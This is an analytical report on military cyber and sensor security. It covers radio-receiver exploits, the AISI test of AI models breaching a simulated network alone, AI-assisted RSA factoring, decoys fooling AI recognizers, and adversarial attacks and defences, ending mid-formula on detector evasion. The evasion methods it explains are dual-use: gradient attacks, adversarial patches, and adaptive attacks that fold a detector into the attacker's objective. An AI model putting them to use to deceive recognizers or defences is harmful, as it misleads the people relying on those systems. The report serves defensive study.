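
Intruders can get in through a radio receiver, though network defenses usually guard cables and internet connections. Software in the receiver turns the incoming signal into bits, finds where the message begins and how long it is, and passes the contents on. A memory error in any of those steps lets an enemy attack the computer by sending a badly formed message, without needing a password or a cable connection.

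DOT&E reported that "relatively simple" attacks of this kind caused critical disruption to missions in fiscal year 2023. A year earlier, it had reported major disruptions in exercises and a small number of tests, and warned that the Pentagon's cyber defenses concentrated on internet-style networks and left this gap open. The details are secret, so outsiders cannot tell which systems failed or how close the attacker had to be. The findings are also at least three years old, and are best read as evidence that the weakness existed and that testers could exploit it without exotic tools.

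The test office also worried about the wiring inside vehicles and aircraft. Many military aircraft connect their devices with a data bus called MIL-STD-1553, which dates from the 1970s. One controller directs when each device transmits, and the bus cannot verify which device sent a message. That was reasonable when every device on the bus was a sealed box. If one of those boxes is now a radio with exploitable software, the other devices can accept a false message from it as genuine.

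After such an attack, a computer that has run the attacker's code may stay compromised for months, whereas a jammed link recovers when the jammer stops. Unlike a jammer, the attacker must send a signal the receiver can read, so high power alone isn't enough. Authentication helps only if the receiver checks the tag before interpreting the rest of the message. Some receivers, such as the aircraft transponders that answer radio queries about identity, have to accept signals from strangers, so their main protection is memory-safe code and strict compartments. DOT&E's testers spent two years collecting data on what happens to missions when transponders fail.

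### What AI changed in 2026

Until recently, moving through a well-defended network took skilled people weeks. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a test of whether AI models could do it alone. Its simulated company network, Zero Energy, took five months to build and secure, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) states that the builders planted no route in. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

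| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its earlier test networks. All twelve runs succeeded, but the true success rate could be as low as 78 percent at 95 percent confidence, since 0.78^12 is about 0.05.

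The test conditions favored the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The result therefore doesn't show that a member of the public could break into a company with the released version. An enemy state, however, may have its own models and no reason to leave safeguards on.

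For an army, the most important limitation of the test is that it had no defenders. A trained team might have noticed 15 hours of experiments and cut the intruder off. But DOT&E wrote in 2022 that many critical US missions lacked capable cyber defenders, so the test may have been fairly realistic for some military networks. Zero Energy also imitated a company's network and had no jammed links, vehicle buses or classified gateways. Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model's success rate on "Hard" challenges was 39 percent, up from its predecessor's 17 percent, but that neither model solved any "Elite" challenges.

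Attackers outside the laboratory have begun to use such tools. Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the NCSC saw a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026, none of which exploited new weaknesses. Defenders are also finding flaws faster. Martin (2026) reports in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that developers of the Linux kernel, which runs a large share of the world's servers, fixed more than a thousand flaws in a single month.

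A published fix also helps attackers, because comparing the old and new versions reveals the flaw. Suppose an army takes 30 days to install a fix everywhere. If attackers need 20 days to turn it into a working attack, the army is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts their work to one day, the exposure grows to 29 days. The NCSC now wants organizations to patch within hours and to connect less to the internet, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

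An army at the front will often be unable to patch that quickly. A 50-megabyte update takes 11 hours over a 10 kbit/s link, even if nothing else is using the link. Sending only the changed parts, perhaps one megabyte, takes about 13 minutes. Somebody also has to check that the fix does not break the software that aims the guns, and a bad update sent to every unit at once would itself be a common-cause failure. Units that cannot patch quickly need defenses that change less often even more, such as limits on which machines can connect to each other. An unpatched server is much less dangerous if the fuel clerk's laptop cannot connect to it.

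### Old keys in equipment with long lives

AI has also made some cryptographic keys easier to attack. RSA, an encryption and signing method from the 1970s, uses a public key that contains the product of two large prime numbers. Anyone who finds the primes can compute the private key, then read messages encrypted with the public key or forge the owner's signatures. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis of Anthropic used the company's AI model Claude to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number, setting the second record in 16 days. He published the two primes in *RSA-896* (2026).

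Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the computation took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, according to Eisele (2026), in *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?*. That works out at roughly 1,100 GPUs. The mathematics was old, and AI supplied the engineering. The standard estimate of the work needed to factor a number N with the best published method is

work ≈ exp(1.923 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3))

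By this formula, breaking a 1,024-bit key takes about 30 times as much work as breaking RSA-896, or 900 GPU-years, which an organization with 10,000 GPUs could do in about a month. A 2,048-bit key, the usual minimum today, takes about 35 billion times as much work as RSA-896, or around a trillion GPU-years. The formula is rough, but no plausible error in it would make a 2,048-bit key feasible to break. Ivezic (2026), in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*, also says that ordinary computers can't break 2,048-bit keys.

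That reassurance holds only for published methods. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies moved up the replacement of their own older cryptography by several years, to the first half of 2027, which suggests they take the findings seriously.

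Armies keep equipment far longer than technology companies do. A vehicle radio bought in 2005 may serve until 2040, and the public key it uses to check software updates may be in read-only memory. If that key is a 1,024-bit RSA key, an enemy who factors it can sign a malicious update that the radio will accept as genuine. Replacing the key may require a new circuit board in every vehicle. Factoring does not threaten the secret keys that radios share for frequency hopping and encryption, unless the radios use RSA to distribute them.

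Secrecy has a different deadline, because an enemy can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it later. The US National Security Agency (NSA) says adversaries are already collecting such traffic, according to *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Suppose a plan must stay secret for 10 years, the army needs 8 years to replace its equipment, and the enemy will be able to break the old keys in 15 years. Any such plan sent from the sixth year until the replacement is complete will become readable while it still needs to be secret. War plans and radar performance data are therefore worth storing, but a report of three vehicles at the edge of a wood loses its value within hours, so recording it gains the enemy little.

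New equipment for US national security systems must meet the NSA's post-quantum rules from January 1, 2027, and the agency had set 2030 for phasing out older systems that cannot be updated, according to AiSeek's *NSA、国家安全保障システム全体で耐量子暗号への即時移行を要請* (2026). Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the agency also wants designs that let engineers swap one algorithm for another, because the new methods may weaken too. AI has already found a quantum attack on the mathematical problems behind two of the new standards, although CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of cryptographers, judges it far slower in practice than earlier attacks that were already infeasible. The group recommends going ahead with the new standards at the highest security level each application can support, and combining methods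 that rest on different mathematics.

Post-quantum signatures can be slow to send over a weak radio link. A signature at the highest level of ML-DSA, the main post-quantum signature standard, is 4,627 bytes long, compared with 64 bytes for a common older kind. At 10 kbit/s, sending the ML-DSA signature takes 3.7 seconds, 46 times as long as sending the 100-byte target report it would protect. Armies can avoid most of this delay by using the long signatures for software updates and for setting up shared keys, and protecting each report with a short tag computed from a shared key.

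## Filtering decoys and false reports

Authentication cannot detect false reports from a sensor that an intruder controls, or reveal that a launcher in an accurate picture is an inflatable decoy. Staff can often catch an intruder's false reports by comparing them with reports from other sensors, because the intruder usually controls only a few sensors. This comparison fails against a decoy because uncompromised sensors also report it as a launcher.

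### Why a median withstands false readings

Five sensors measure how far a column of vehicles has travelled along a road. Four report 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2 km. An intruder controls the fifth and reports 24 km. The average is 8.0 km, and the intruder can move it anywhere by choosing a different number. The median, the middle value after sorting, is 4.1 km. Whatever the fifth sensor reports, the median stays between 4.0 and 4.1 km.

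A trimmed mean removes the f highest and f lowest readings and averages the rest. With f = 1, it drops the 24 km and 3.9 km readings and gives 4.1 km. Both methods need at least 2f + 1 sensors to withstand f compromised ones, because a majority of false readings would determine the middle value.

The intruder can still shift the result within the spread of the honest readings. That is harmless when those readings lie within 300 m of one another, but less so when they differ by several kilometers. The median also wastes some information when every sensor is honest. With many sensors and errors that follow a bell curve, the median needs about 57 percent more sensors to match the precision of an average.

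### Getting every command post to agree

A compromised node can also send different reports to different recipients, so that two headquarters act on different information. Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), in *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, worked out how many participants it takes to prevent this. They imagined generals, some of them traitors, who communicate only by messenger and must all attack or all retreat.

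With three participants, a single traitor can prevent the honest two from agreeing on an order. Suppose a brigade headquarters sends an order to batteries A and B. Battery A receives "fire", but B tells it that the order was "hold". Either B is lying or headquarters is compromised and sent two different orders, and A cannot tell which. A must obey headquarters in case it is honest, so A fires. By the same reasoning, an honest B that received "hold" must hold. If headquarters is the traitor, one battery therefore fires while the other does not.

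A third battery solves the problem. Each battery passes the order it received to the other two and follows the majority, or a default order if there is no majority. If one battery lies, each honest battery still has two true copies and one false one. If headquarters sends conflicting orders, all three batteries end up with the same set of orders and make the same choice.

Agreement despite f traitors requires at least 3f + 1 participants. If 3f were enough, three generals could each simulate f participants and reach agreement despite one traitor, which is impossible. Lamport and colleagues proved that rough agreement, where honest generals only have to attack within ten minutes of one another, requires just as many participants.

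Their method also requires many messages. If each participant shares one report, four participants exchange 36 messages, while seven, enough to tolerate two traitors, exchange 1,092. With 100-byte messages on a shared 10 kbit/s channel, the exchange takes about three seconds for four participants and about a minute and a half for seven.

The proof that 3f + 1 participants can tolerate f faulty ones assumes that every message arrives intact, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that the recipient can detect a missing message. Jamming breaks the first assumption, so a jammed honest participant must count as faulty. A group of seven can tolerate two faulty participants, so if two honest ones are jammed, it can no longer tolerate a traitor.

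Signatures that nobody can forge remove the 3f + 1 requirement. Battery B cannot invent a "hold" order without headquarters' signature, and if headquarters signed both orders, the batteries can show each other the conflicting orders as proof. The short tags that protect ordinary reports are not enough if all three share one key, because B could then compute a valid tag itself. The batteries need public-key signatures, each of which can take several seconds to send over a slow link. The batteries can still agree on a false report, so finding the right value takes a majority of honest sensors even if every message is signed.

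### Tracking a target with corrupted sensors

Sensors often measure different things, so software cannot simply take the median of their readings. To estimate a truck's state, meaning its position and speed, it may have to combine positions from a camera with speeds from a radar. Engineers call a system observable if the measurements over time determine its state uniquely. Shoukry and Tabuada (2013) proved in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* that software can recover the state despite s corrupted sensors if and only if the system stays observable after any 2s sensors are removed.

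When s sensors may be giving false readings, two explanations can fit the same data. The truck may be at one place if one group of s sensors is wrong, and at another if a different group of s is wrong. Only the sensors outside both groups can distinguish between these explanations, so the sensors left after removing any 2s must be enough to determine the state.

What the sensors measure therefore matters as well as how many there are. Suppose two sensors measure the truck's position and three measure its speed. An intruder makes one position sensor report the truck 2 km too far along the road. The speed readings fit both reported positions equally well, so nobody can tell which is right, even though four of the five sensors are accurate. A third position sensor would help, but more speed sensors would not. No arrangement works once the intruder controls half the sensors or more.

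Shoukry and Tabuada assume that the truck moves according to a known linear model, that honest sensors have no noise and that the intruder controls the same sensors throughout. Real sensors are noisy, and a slightly falsified reading can be mistaken for ordinary error. *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) also guarantees exact recovery only when there is no noise. *How to Secure Distributed Filters Under Sensor Attacks* (2020) covers networks whose sensors estimate the state jointly, without a central computer. Its guarantee needs the stricter condition that, after any 2s sensors are removed, the rest can determine the state from a single moment's measurements.

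| Task | To withstand one compromised node | To withstand two |
|---|---|---|
| Median of one quantity | 3 sensors | 5 sensors |
| Recovering a target's state, if each sensor alone could determine it | 3 sensors | 5 sensors |
| Agreement without signatures | 4 participants | 7 participants |

These minimums assume no common-cause failure, such as a software flaw that lets an attacker into every drone of the same model. The extra sensors should therefore run different software, which adds to the cost of training and spare parts.

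### What a recognizer's report is worth

None of this helps against a good decoy, because the honest majority is mistaken too. Software has to ask how much more often a real launcher would produce the report than a decoy would:

odds after the report = odds before × (rate for real launchers / rate for decoys)

Suppose real launchers and decoys are equally common, and an AI recognizer reports "launcher" for 95 percent of real launchers and 80 percent of good decoys. A "launcher" report multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the probability of a real launcher from 50 to only 54 percent. Improving the recognizer to catch 99 percent of real launchers would raise that to 55 percent. Halving its error rate on decoys, from 80 to 40 percent, would raise it to 70 percent, but a test set without decoys would not show this improvement.

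If observers see an independent cue, such as deep ruts left by a heavy vehicle, beside 90 percent of real launchers and 20 percent of decoys, finding ruts multiplies the odds that a launcher is real by 4.5 and raises the probability to 84 percent. If a drone looks for ruts and finds none, the probability falls to 13 percent.

If the enemy buys more decoys, so that there are four for every real launcher, the same two reports give a probability of 57 percent instead of 84. The rates also have to come from trials against realistic decoys, and they go out of date when the enemy improves its decoys. Such trials could be part of ordinary training. A Chinese drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its drills in August 2023, according to Defense One, which recommends that every major US exercise include them too.

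### Counting one source twice

Multiplying the odds for each report is correct only if the reports are independent. Suppose the drone's report of ruts reaches the brigade both directly and in a battalion summary. If the software counts it twice, it displays 96 percent instead of 84, so the chance of a decoy appears to be 4 percent when it is 16. Video can cause the same error within seconds. If the recognizer labels ten frames of the same object "launcher" and the software treats them as ten independent reports, the probability rises from 54 to 85 percent, although the extra frames add almost no new evidence.

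Many pairs of reports are neither copies nor fully independent. For these, the odds should be multiplied by how often the second report occurs with real launchers, divided by how often it occurs with decoys that have already passed the first check. If the second report occurs with 90 percent of real launchers, and ruts that fool one drone also fool a second 80 percent of the time, the second report multiplies the odds by 0.90/0.80, or 1.125, raising the probability from 84 to 86 percent.

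Readers of war news can mistake repeated reports of one figure for independent estimates. In November 2026, 24 Канал's *120 миллионов на надувные самолеты и танки* (2026) reported that Russia had imported at least $120 million worth of inflatable decoys from China. Brüggmann (2026), in *Russische Attrappen im Ukraine-Krieg*, gave about 110 million euros, and Militarnyi's *Russia Uses Chinese Inflatable Mock-Ups of Military Equipment to Distract Ukrainian Strikes* (2026) gave 10 billion rubles. All three are the same figure in different currencies, drawn from customs data from the trade-data company Import Genius. Militarnyi points out that the same customs code covers sports and tourism goods, so Russia's spending on decoys could be much lower.

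Source tracking prevents the most obvious double counting. Each observation gets an identifier, such as "drone 7, image 312", and every report based on it carries that identifier. If the recognizer's label, an analyst's note and the battalion summary all list image 312, the software counts one observation. A 12-byte identifier adds about a hundredth of a second to a message at 10 kbit/s. If scouts discover that the launcher in the image is inflatable, the software can also use the identifier to find and correct every estimate that relied on it.

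The identifier is lost when somebody retypes a report by hand, and an ally or intelligence agency may withhold it to protect a source. Software can then combine reports using covariance intersection, which avoids understating the error however strongly the reports depend on each other. If two position estimates each have an expected error of 10 m, treating them as independent gives a combined error of 7 m, while covariance intersection leaves it at 10 m. Covariance intersection therefore loses some precision when the reports really are independent.

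Neither source tracking nor a model's stated confidence can reveal that two different sensors detected the same decoy. Defense Advancement's *U.S. Army AI Research Strengthens Certainty in Battlefield Decision-Making* (2021) describes Army-backed work to train neural networks to be right when they report high confidence, including when an enemy has infiltrated sensors. This could help with poor or contradictory data, but a convincing decoy produces clear, consistent data.

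### Making a decoy harder to fake

Using different types of sensor forces the enemy to fake more than a vehicle's appearance. A plain inflatable tank has no hot engine and sends no radio signals, but better decoys may pass heat and radio checks. Militarnyi reports that the Chinese manufacturer Gauss advertises models that imitate both signatures, as well as inflatable shelters that give off heat as if real equipment were inside. These are the seller's claims, but any shelter is hard to check with a camera because there is no visible vehicle to inspect.

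One deceiver can supply two apparently independent cues. In a 2025 exercise in Germany, soldiers from a US brigade of the 10th Mountain Division put radio emitters next to inflatable guns and hid their real artillery elsewhere. The opposing force detected the signals, sent a drone or scout to confirm them, saw the inflatable guns and fired at them three times, according to TWZ's *Inflatable Decoys Paired With Faked Radio Signals Used To Bait Artillery* (2025). The opposing force had sensibly used two types of sensor and a visual check, but a unit that sets out a fake gun can easily add a fake signal, so the second cue was much weaker evidence than it seemed.

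The most useful cues are those the enemy finds hardest to imitate. A real tank leaves deep ruts in soft ground, but an inflatable one, light enough for a few soldiers to carry, does not. A working battery needs regular deliveries of fuel and ammunition. To fake these deliveries, the enemy would have to run real trucks for days.

Watching an object over time also helps, because real launchers tend to move. Suppose they stay in one place for two hours on average, while a decoy has a 95 percent chance of staying put in any two-hour period. If the object with an 84 percent probability of being real is still there after two hours, that probability falls to 67 percent. If it is still there after four hours, the probability falls to 44 percent. The enemy can counter this by moving decoys at night or by leaving real launchers parked.

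Waiting also risks losing the target, since a real launcher with that average stay has a 39 percent chance of leaving within an hour. A commander can often learn more in less time by sending a drone for another look. The second flight should examine the features that differ most between real launchers and decoys, perhaps by flying low and viewing the site from the side to check for ruts, instead of repeating the same picture from above. Even this may be too slow. Dolan (2025), in *Like Moths to a False Flame*, writes that rapid links between sensors and weapons have shortened the process so much that detection often leads to immediate engagement.

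### Decoys at Zhurihe and in Ukraine

The Chinese military tells of an exercise in which decoys fooled an AI-assisted targeting system. At the Zhurihe training ground in the Gobi Desert, the Blue force fired at night on Red's artillery and appeared to destroy it. When Blue began to move its guns to avoid return fire, the exercise controllers called a halt and announced that Blue had already lost more than half its fire units. In Defense One's retelling, the Red commander explained that Red had set out decoy guns and "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. Blue's sensors and AI-assisted targeting mistook these for real targets, and Blue's fire revealed where its guns were.

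According to the US Army's Transformation and Training Command (T2COM, 2026), Blue is the designated enemy force in Chinese exercises. The story is therefore the Chinese military's own account, told by the winning commander, of beating a stand-in for a foreign opponent. It doesn't include how often Blue's AI mistook decoys for guns, or separate the AI's errors from those of Blue's officers. It is good evidence of what the PLA trains for but does little to show how an American recognition model would perform. The trap is plausible, since the US brigade in Germany did much the same, using radar to trace the opposing force's shells back to its guns and then "destroying" them with simulated fire. In both exercises, the side that fired at a decoy lost guns as well as ammunition.

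Russia and Ukraine both use decoys in combat. Michael Kofman of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told The Telegraph, as quoted by Militarnyi, that decoys matter more now because constant drone surveillance has made large equipment hard to hide. Some inflatable decoy aircraft cost only a few hundred dollars. *From inflatable Chinese jets to fake F-16s* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Ukraine builds copies of artillery and armored vehicles from wood and other cheap materials, and that a Russian strike has destroyed a fake Ukrainian F-16.

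Some deceptions exploit the way the other side searches. After a Russian gun fires, Ukrainian drone crews look for it, and the first weapon they find may be a dummy placed in view near the real one. Defense Express' *russian Forces Use Decoy Kozerog Launcher to Mislead Ukrainian Drone Reconnaissance* (2026) reports that Ukraine's 42nd Brigade found a dummy Kozerog launcher of this kind. The brigade also described a wrecked tank that Russian troops had camouflaged to look like the one that had fired, while the working tank sat in a better-hidden shelter nearby. The crews knew that a weapon had fired from the area, but they wrongly assumed it was the first one they found. Finding a dummy may therefore be a reason to keep searching around it.

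Other decoys target machines or air defenses. Russian troops have set up false firing positions with mannequins to distract Ukrainian drones that use machine vision, according to УНН's *росіяни почали розставляти манекени солдатів на ТОТ, щоб обдурити українські дрони* (2026). A Russian soldier quoted in Кошеленко's *Боец Тюкала* (2026) said that Ukraine sends empty drones first, to use up Russian ammunition, and then armed ones. The soldier's unit shoots at everything that flies past, which avoids mistaking an armed drone for an empty one but uses up ammunition on the empty ones.

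Deception can also use sound. *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) reports that before an attack near the village of Lyptsi in December 2024, Ukrainian drones dropped loudspeakers behind Russian lines to play recordings of Ukrainian voices. Robotic vehicles then attacked where the Russians did not expect it and took the trench.

These cases show that decoys are common and sometimes draw fire, but not what share of attacks hit decoys, which planners would need to know. That share is hard to measure because an army may never learn that it hit a decoy, and the army that placed the decoy has reasons both to publicize the hit and to conceal it.

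### True reports that look false

A strict filter can also discard a true report because it is unexpected. Suppose staff officers put the chance of tanks coming through a certain forest at 1 percent, and the software deletes any report that leaves the probability below 10 percent. A scout's report that multiplies the odds by 4.5 raises the probability to only 4 percent, so the software deletes it. The software also deletes a second and a third independent report of equal strength, because it assesses each one starting from 1 percent. If it had kept all three, the probability would have reached 48 percent.

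A median can cause a similar mistake. If four sensors watch an empty road and only the fifth can see into the forest, the median discards the one report that matters. Using a median to protect against compromised sensors assumes that honest sensors agree, but they may not when they see different things. A test that rejects reports far from a prediction, like the chi-square test for satellite fixes, can also discard a true report when the enemy has done something unusual.

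NATO doctrine, as Ryan and Singer summarize it, advises deception planners to reinforce what an opponent already believes, because that is easier than changing it. A filter that favors expected reports would accept such a deception and reject a scout's report that contradicts it.

The objection is strong against deleting reports but much weaker against giving them low weight. Source tracking does not penalize a report for being surprising, since it only stops one observation from being counted several times. A system can keep the forest report, display it as unconfirmed and send a drone to check. The probability required before a battery fires is a separate choice, which depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

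Checking every odd report also uses up resources. Ryan and Singer distinguish deception that builds confidence in a wrong answer from deception that simply increases doubt, and an enemy can increase doubt cheaply by setting out more decoys. Militarnyi notes that Russian decoys force Ukraine to verify targets again before using scarce precision weapons, so they can be useful to Russia even when nobody fires at them. A commander could limit the resources spent on checking by reserving a fixed share of drone flights, perhaps one in five, for reports that contradict the current picture. The enemy could then waste only those flights, and a scout who sees tanks in the forest would still have a chance of having the report checked.

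## Recognition models and manipulated inputs

An AI recognizer that finds 95 percent of launchers in ordinary pictures may miss almost all of them if an enemy alters the pictures or the launchers. These evasion attacks don't change the model's files, so a signature check on the software won't detect them. Researchers have carried them out on computers for more than a decade, but how often they would work on a battlefield is still disputed.

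### How a small change crosses a boundary

A recognition model receives its input as a list of numbers. For a color photograph, the numbers are the red, green and blue brightness of each pixel; for a radar image, the strength of each echo; and for a radio signal, a series of voltage samples. The model computes a score for each class, such as "tank" or "truck", and reports the class with the highest score. Each possible input can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the boundary between "tank" and "truck" lies where the two scores are equal.

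A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 brightness values, and a small change to each can add up to a large change in a model's score. A very simple model might multiply each value, on a scale from 0 to 1, by a weight of 0.001 or −0.001 and add the results, labelling the picture "tank" if the total is positive and "truck" if it is negative. If an attacker shifts every value by 4/255, or four steps on the usual 0-to-255 scale, in the direction that lowers the total, the total falls by about 2.4. A picture that scored 1.0 then scores −1.4 and is labelled "truck". Random noise of the same size typically moves the total by only 0.006, because its effects mostly cancel. A person would probably notice neither change.

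Real networks have curved boundaries, but over short distances many behave much like this simple model. The attacker computes the gradient, which measures how each input number affects the model's error, and moves every number one small step in the direction that increases the error. Projected gradient descent repeats this step while keeping the total change within a limit.

An attacker who cannot obtain a model can train a substitute and attack that instead, because an altered input that fools one model often fools another. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US research organization RAND, measured how much keeping a model secret protects it. The small network in the report correctly labeled 73 percent of tiny pictures from ten classes before any attack.

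| What the attacker knows | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|
| The model's weights | 8% |
| Its training data and design | 10% |
| Its design only | 15% |
| Its training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing would score 10 percent, so the model was nearly useless even with complete secrecy. Zhang and colleagues caution that other models may give different results. They still advise the Pentagon to protect weights and training data, because an attacker without them needs more resources.

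### Altered pixels, printed patterns and camouflage

An attacker has to break into the system to change every pixel by a chosen amount, and an intruder usually has simpler options, such as deleting the report. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) notes that an ordinary cyberattack on the AI part of a system is often more practical for an intruder than a mathematical one. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023) calls strong cyber defense the first line against many, and probably most, attacks on AI.

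An attacker without access to a model's digital input has to change the object itself. In DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery* (2024), Matt Turek of DARPA described a specially computed sticker that could make a model overlook a tank or label it a school bus. Researchers call such a pattern an adversarial patch. It has to work after printing, in changing light, and from angles and distances the attacker doesn't control. Designers therefore compute it over many simulated views, which tends to produce a large, colorful pattern instead of an invisible one.

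Ordinary camouflage requires no knowledge of any model. A net over a tank hides its outline from both people and software, but a person will usually still recognize a tank with a bright patch on it. Human review is therefore a good defense against patches, but only if somebody looks at the picture. If staff review only the model's detections, they won't see a picture in which a patch made the model miss the tank.

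### Training on the worst case

The defense that has held up best in tests is adversarial training, which shows a model manipulated pictures with their correct labels while it is still learning. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave it a standard form:

minimize over θ: average of [ maximum over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

θ stands for the model's weights, x for a training picture and y for its correct label. L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. S is the set of changes the defender wants to withstand, for example every change of at most 4/255 per number. The inner part finds the allowed change δ that raises the loss most, and the outer part selects weights that keep that highest loss small. In practice, the training software runs projected gradient descent on each picture and then adjusts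 the weights so that the model labels the altered version correctly. With ten attack steps per picture, training takes roughly eleven times as much computation as usual.

In 2017, Mądry and colleagues' best model classified 46 percent of the same kind of tiny pictures correctly under attack. Newer models do about as well or somewhat better on a much harder task, sorting full-size photographs from the ImageNet collection into 1,000 classes. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) measured a range of them with AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attack methods, allowing changes of up to 4/255. The names in the table are standard network designs.

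| Model | Accuracy on ordinary pictures | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-50-2 (2020) | 70.5% | 40.0% |
| Swin-B (2022) | 75.3% | 38.8% |
| ConvNeXt-S (2023) | 75.0% | 53.6% |
| Swin-B (2024) | 79.1% | 53.1% |

Without adversarial training, such networks typically score close to zero under this attack, so the gain is large. But the 2024 model still gets nearly half the pictures wrong when an attacker makes changes that a person would hardly see. It also does slightly worse on ordinary pictures. A Swin-B with normal training gets about 83.5 percent of these right, around four percentage points more than the 2024 model and eight more than the 2022 model. These comparisons somewhat understate the loss in accuracy, because a buyer could choose an ordinary model with a better design than Swin-B. *VanillaBench* (2026) therefore also compares each robust model with the best ordinary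 model available by the same year.

The choice of S is a bigger problem for an army than the lost accuracy. A limit of four brightness steps fits an intruder who quietly edits image files, but an enemy soldier with paint can exceed it. Training against one kind of change often gives little protection against another. *Auto-ART* (2026) cites a benchmark of 16 models, nine kinds of attack and 20 strengths, in which worst-case accuracy across the attacks fell below random guessing. Accuracy can fall that low because the attacker picks whichever change makes the model wrong, while a random guess is sometimes right. A developer can add simulated patches to S, but the model then learns to resist patches like the simulated ones.

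### What a certificate guarantees

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a stronger attack may find a harmful change that the training missed. Randomized smoothing does give one. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to many copies of a picture, have an ordinary model label each copy and report the most common label. The model has to train on noisy pictures first, or it will fail on them.

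Let σ be the noise level, pA the share of noisy copies that get the most common label, and pB the share that get the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues proved that no change shorter than R can alter the reported label, where

R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

The inverse-normal score, Φ⁻¹, converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the scores are 2.33 and −2.33, and R is 0.25 × 4.65, or about 1.16. The length of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the numbers.

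The proof works by finding the worst possible model. Altering the picture moves the whole cloud of noisy copies by the same amount. Among all models that label 99 percent of the original copies "tank", the one most sensitive to this move has a flat boundary at right angles to it. That boundary has to lie 2.33 times the noise level, or 1.16, from the original picture to leave 99 percent of the cloud on the tank side. The attacker has to move the center of the cloud by at least 1.16 before half the copies change label. For any other model with the same 99 percent, the move has to be at least as large.

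Software cannot compute the shares exactly, so it estimates them from samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per photograph, which took 110 seconds and left at most a 0.1 percent chance of a false certificate. A label without a certificate needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds. With 100 copies and a noise level of 0.25, the software declined to label 12 percent of photographs. An attacker can provoke more refusals, which leave staff without a label rather than with a wrong one.

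On ImageNet photographs, smoothing with a noise level of 0.5 gave the right label with a certified radius of at least 1.0 for 37 percent of pictures. Accuracy on ordinary pictures was 57 percent, compared with about 76 percent for the same network with normal training and no noise. Certifying a radius of 3.0 required twice the noise, which lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures to 44 percent, and 12 percent of pictures got the right label with a certified radius of at least 3.0.

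These radii are small. A change of length 1.0 could move one number across the full brightness range, or shift a thousand numbers by eight steps each. A change of length 1.16 spread evenly over a whole photograph shifts each number by less than one brightness step. The 4/255 change used to test adversarial training has a length of about 6.1, well outside the certificate. A patch covering 5 percent of the picture that shifts each number there by half the brightness range has a length of 43.

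A new paint scheme changes most of a vehicle's pixels by large amounts, so no certificate of this kind covers it. Certificates also do not protect against full-size decoys, because they guarantee that nearby pictures get the same label, but not that the label is right. A model can therefore label a sharp photograph of an inflatable launcher "launcher" with a certified radius of 1.16. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes an attack on certified defenses, the "Shadow Attack", in which Ghiasi and colleagues exploited the same gap. They altered pictures by more than the certified distance, but smoothly enough to look natural, and obtained wrong labels with strong certificates.

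Researchers have since adapted smoothing to other shapes of noise, including versions that certify larger changes in some directions than in others, according to *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022). But *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) finds that certified radii are typically still smaller than changes a person cannot see, and that no current defense combines guarantees, practical robustness and the ability to scale to large models.

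### Detectors, filters and ensembles

Developers can also check a model's inputs without changing the model. Software can blur or compress a picture and raise an alarm if the label changes. Developers can also train a second model to detect manipulated pictures, or have several models vote. Each of these measures makes an attack harder for someone who does not know about it.

An attacker who does know can include the defense in the calculation. Against a detector, the attacker searches for a change that minimizes

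(score of the correct label) + c × (detector's alarm score)

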